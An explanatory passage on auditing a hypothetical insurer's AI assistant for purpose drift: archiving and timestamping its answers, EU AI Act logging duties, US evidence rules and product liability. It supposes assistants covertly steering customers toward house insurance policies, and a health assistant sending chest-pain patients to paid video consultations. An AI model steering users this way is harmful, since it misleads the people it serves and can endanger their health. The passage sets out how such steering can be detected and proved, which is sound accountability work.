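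This works only if the group can prove which hash it had last year, since it could have edited the answers and calculated a new hash. On the day of each test, the group should send the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the answers. EU law presumes that a timestamp from a "qualified" service is accurate and that the data haven't changed since. The group can also give a copy to an independent custodian, such as a university library, to protect against loss and to have a witness with no stake in the dispute.

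These measures don't show that the original sample was fair. Suppose the assistant has always recommended the house policy 37.5% of the time. Last year the group collected ten batches of 100 answers and kept only the batch with the fewest house recommendations, typically about 30. This year it collects ten more batches and keeps only the one with the most, typically about 45. The archive shows a rise from 30% to 45%, with matching hashes and genuine timestamps, although the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

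To rule this out, the group can write a plan that lists the questions, the number of answers, the dates and the scoring rules, and timestamp it before asking the first question. If the group also numbers every request, a missing batch will leave a gap in the numbering. It would be better still for the custodian to send the questions itself, because that would also show that the answers came from the insurer's assistant. A hash can't show this, since an invented answer also has a valid hash. Even then, a timestamp can't show that the chosen questions resemble what customers ask.

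### Real customers' conversations

Questions about invented customers contain no personal data, which is a good reason to rely on them. Donated conversations are more sensitive, because someone shopping for health insurance may mention an illness, a salary or a child's name. EU data protection law doesn't allow organisations to keep such details longer than they need them. It also gives people a right to have those details erased, with exceptions that include legal claims. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act and confirms that data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act.

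If a single hash covers the whole archive, deleting one conversation changes the hash, and nobody can verify the rest. The group should therefore hash each conversation separately and timestamp the list of hashes. It can then delete one conversation and still prove that the others are intact.

Deletion can also bias the sample. If customers the assistant misled are embarrassed and withdraw more often than others, the remaining conversations will make the assistant look better than it was. The group should count the withdrawals and report them with its results.

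Companies face the same conflict on a much larger scale. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. From that September, it no longer had to preserve new outputs.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

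The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification, which can include an unplanned change to the system's intended purpose. In principle, the logs' scope therefore includes purpose drift.

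However, the article doesn't specify which events most systems have to record. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A lender's log might record the time and outcome of every loan decision but not the instructions the system was given.

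Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024). Article 26 of the Act sets the same minimum for deployers. Suppose a lender changes its system on March 1 and a borrowers' group becomes suspicious in November. The lender could have deleted February's logs by the end of August, leaving no record of how the system behaved before the change.

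The Act requires a provider to keep its technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system reaches the market. That documentation must describe the relevant changes the provider has made, so an investigator could find a record of a change years after the logs of its effects are gone.

The Digital Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to retain data and documents. This power mainly covers systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms. The insurer runs its assistant on another company's model, so it would normally fall under a national authority. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but a retention order can't recover logs that a company has already deleted.

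None of the logging duties applies yet. The European Union has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company with an older system will therefore have a reason to argue that a new instruction didn't change the design significantly. Archived answers could show how much the system's behaviour had changed, but not whether that counts as a change of design.

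One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, a broader standard on managing AI, came out in 2023. Organisations that follow it should keep event logs at least while a system is in use, but it is much less specific about logging than a dedicated standard would be.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

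Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or puts its own name on one.

Suppose a supplier sells the insurer a general shopping assistant, and the insurer starts using it to price each customer's health insurance. That use is on the Act's high-risk list, so under Article 25 the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system. But if the insurer told the assistant to favour house policies when recommending car insurance, Article 25 wouldn't apply, because recommending car insurance isn't on the list. The Act's most direct provision on changes of purpose therefore wouldn't cover the change that worries the consumer group.

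The definition of intended purpose covers the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as its technical documents, so for a high-risk system, a promise on the provider's website can be part of that purpose. A dated copy of that page would be good evidence of what the system was supposed to do.

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider generally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. This should make it somewhat easier for regulators to work out which company changed which layer.

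### In a US court

A US federal court would first need evidence that the saved answers are what the group says they are. Lawyers call this authentication. The standard is low. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee on evidence rules, describes it as evidence sufficient to support a finding that the item is what it is claimed to be (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The person who ran the test could testify, and the rules also accept a qualified person's certificate that a copy's hash matches the original's.

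The insurer might claim that someone had used AI to write the answers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a challenge over deepfakes. The committee has drafted a rule, 901(c), to hold in reserve. Under the draft, the insurer would first have to produce evidence that the answers were fabricated with generative AI, and the group would then have to show that they were more likely than not authentic. A complete archive with timestamps and an independent custodian would probably meet that standard.

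Reliability is usually harder to establish. If a statistician testifies for the group, Rule 702 requires the group to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The statistician could explain the permutation test and show how much the answers varied between two runs on the same day. The claim that the assistant's goal is to sell house policies would be much harder to defend, because other goals can produce the same answers. US courts also often refuse to let experts testify about what a company intended.

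Proposed Rule 707 would apply much the same reliability standard to AI output that a party presents without an expert. It would probably not cover the assistant's own answers, because the group would be using them as a record of what the assistant recommended, like a recording of a salesperson, rather than as reliable advice about insurance.

The rule could easily apply to the scoring, though. If a language model had labelled 4,000 answers as fair or biased, and the group submitted the totals without an expert, the labels would be used in place of an expert's judgment. A draft note to the rule advises judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The group would therefore need to keep the scorer's exact version, prompt and settings, along with tests of its accuracy against human scorers.

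The rule isn't in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. The committee redrafted the text so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system works.

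Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether this rule and the deepfake rule are necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

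The American Bar Association calls Rule 707 redundant because the existing rules on experts cover complex computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). A search in January 2026 found no case in which anyone had tried to present generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to a submission in a packet of testimony from the U.S. Courts (2026). But the law professor Andrea Roth points out that the current rules already allow parties to present such conclusions without one, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Whichever side is right, the consumer group would be wise to bring an expert.

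### The EU's product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, will give some claimants a way to obtain the deployer's own records. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut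 any of these presumptions.

An archive could help a claimant at the first step. Suppose an assistant on a health website used to tell people with chest pain to go to a hospital, but after an update it recommended the deployer's own video consultations. A patient who had a heart attack could use the old and new answers to make the claim plausible, and then ask for the prompts and test results. The timing of the update also matters, because a manufacturer generally can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when first sold if its own later update caused the defect.

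The directive wouldn't help the insurer's customers, however. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses such as paying $300 too much for a policy. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An assistant that steers customers towards expensive policies may be breaking a promise, but it isn't unsafe in that sense.

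### Who ordered the change, and did they know its effect?

A careful comparison can show that the assistant changed, how much it changed and roughly when. If the group tests it only in January and December, the change could have happened at any time in between. Weekly tests could narrow this to a week or two, if the change is large enough to detect in so few answers. An investigator could then ask the insurer for the emails, contracts and software changes from those weeks, which is much easier to defend than asking for the whole year's records.

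Documents or testimony are usually needed to establish who ordered the change, why, and whether they knew its effect. In the Practice Fusion case, the contract and emails established these facts. A rise from 30% to 45% could result from a sales director's order or from an employee failing to replace some old brochures, and the answers might be identical in either case.

In a memo dated December 3, 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did around its AI, what warnings they had, and what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which the model's supplier doesn't store prompts or outputs. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's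 decision to use it was reasonable given the risks. The memo creates no new duty to keep records, and it is unclear how prosecutors will treat companies that delete data to comply with privacy laws.

According to the memo, a judgement by prosecutors that a company's controls are deficient doesn't necessarily prove what anyone knew or intended, and a system's unexpected behaviour isn't enough on its own to make the company criminally liable. For most offences, a missing log would therefore not prove that the insurer meant to mislead anyone.

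The consumer group can create some evidence of what the insurer knew by sending it the results in a dated letter. If the assistant favours house policies just as strongly three months later, the insurer can hardly claim it was unaware of the problem. But the letter wouldn't show why the insurer made the change.

The letter should also ask the insurer to preserve its prompts, logs and messages. In US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If the company loses records it can't replace, and the judge finds that it meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company.

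### The insurer's best replies

| Reply | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The difference is due to chance. | Enough repeats, and two runs on the same day to measure ordinary variation |
| The group picked the answers that suited it. | A plan with an earlier timestamp, and the custodian's complete record |
| The insurer's policies have improved. | Questions that state the price and cover, with the names swapped |
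| The scoring is wrong. | People who score the old and new answers together, without knowing which are which |
| Real customers don't ask such questions. | Donated conversations |
| The insurer told customers about the change. | Dated copies of its website and terms |
| The developer changed the model. | The same questions put to the model without the insurer's layers, then a replay with the insurer's old prompt |
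| It was a mistake. | Internal messages, and what the insurer did once it knew |

The group can answer most of these from a good archive. Blaming the developer is harder to rebut from outside, but the insurer could settle the matter by producing its old and new prompts. A refusal would give a court or regulator a reason to demand them, but wouldn't prove they contain anything damaging.

The insurer might also produce a prompt that tells the assistant to be impartial. This would be some evidence of good intentions, but it wouldn't explain away the answers. According to Robinson, the Justice Department similarly holds that instructions to "follow the law" don't establish by themselves that a company's controls are effective.

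If the insurer says it made a mistake, it can accept every number in the comparison and dispute only its intent. Intent could decide a criminal case, but it may matter much less in a consumer case. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. But states regulate most US insurance, so the group would have to check whether its state's law requires proof of intent.
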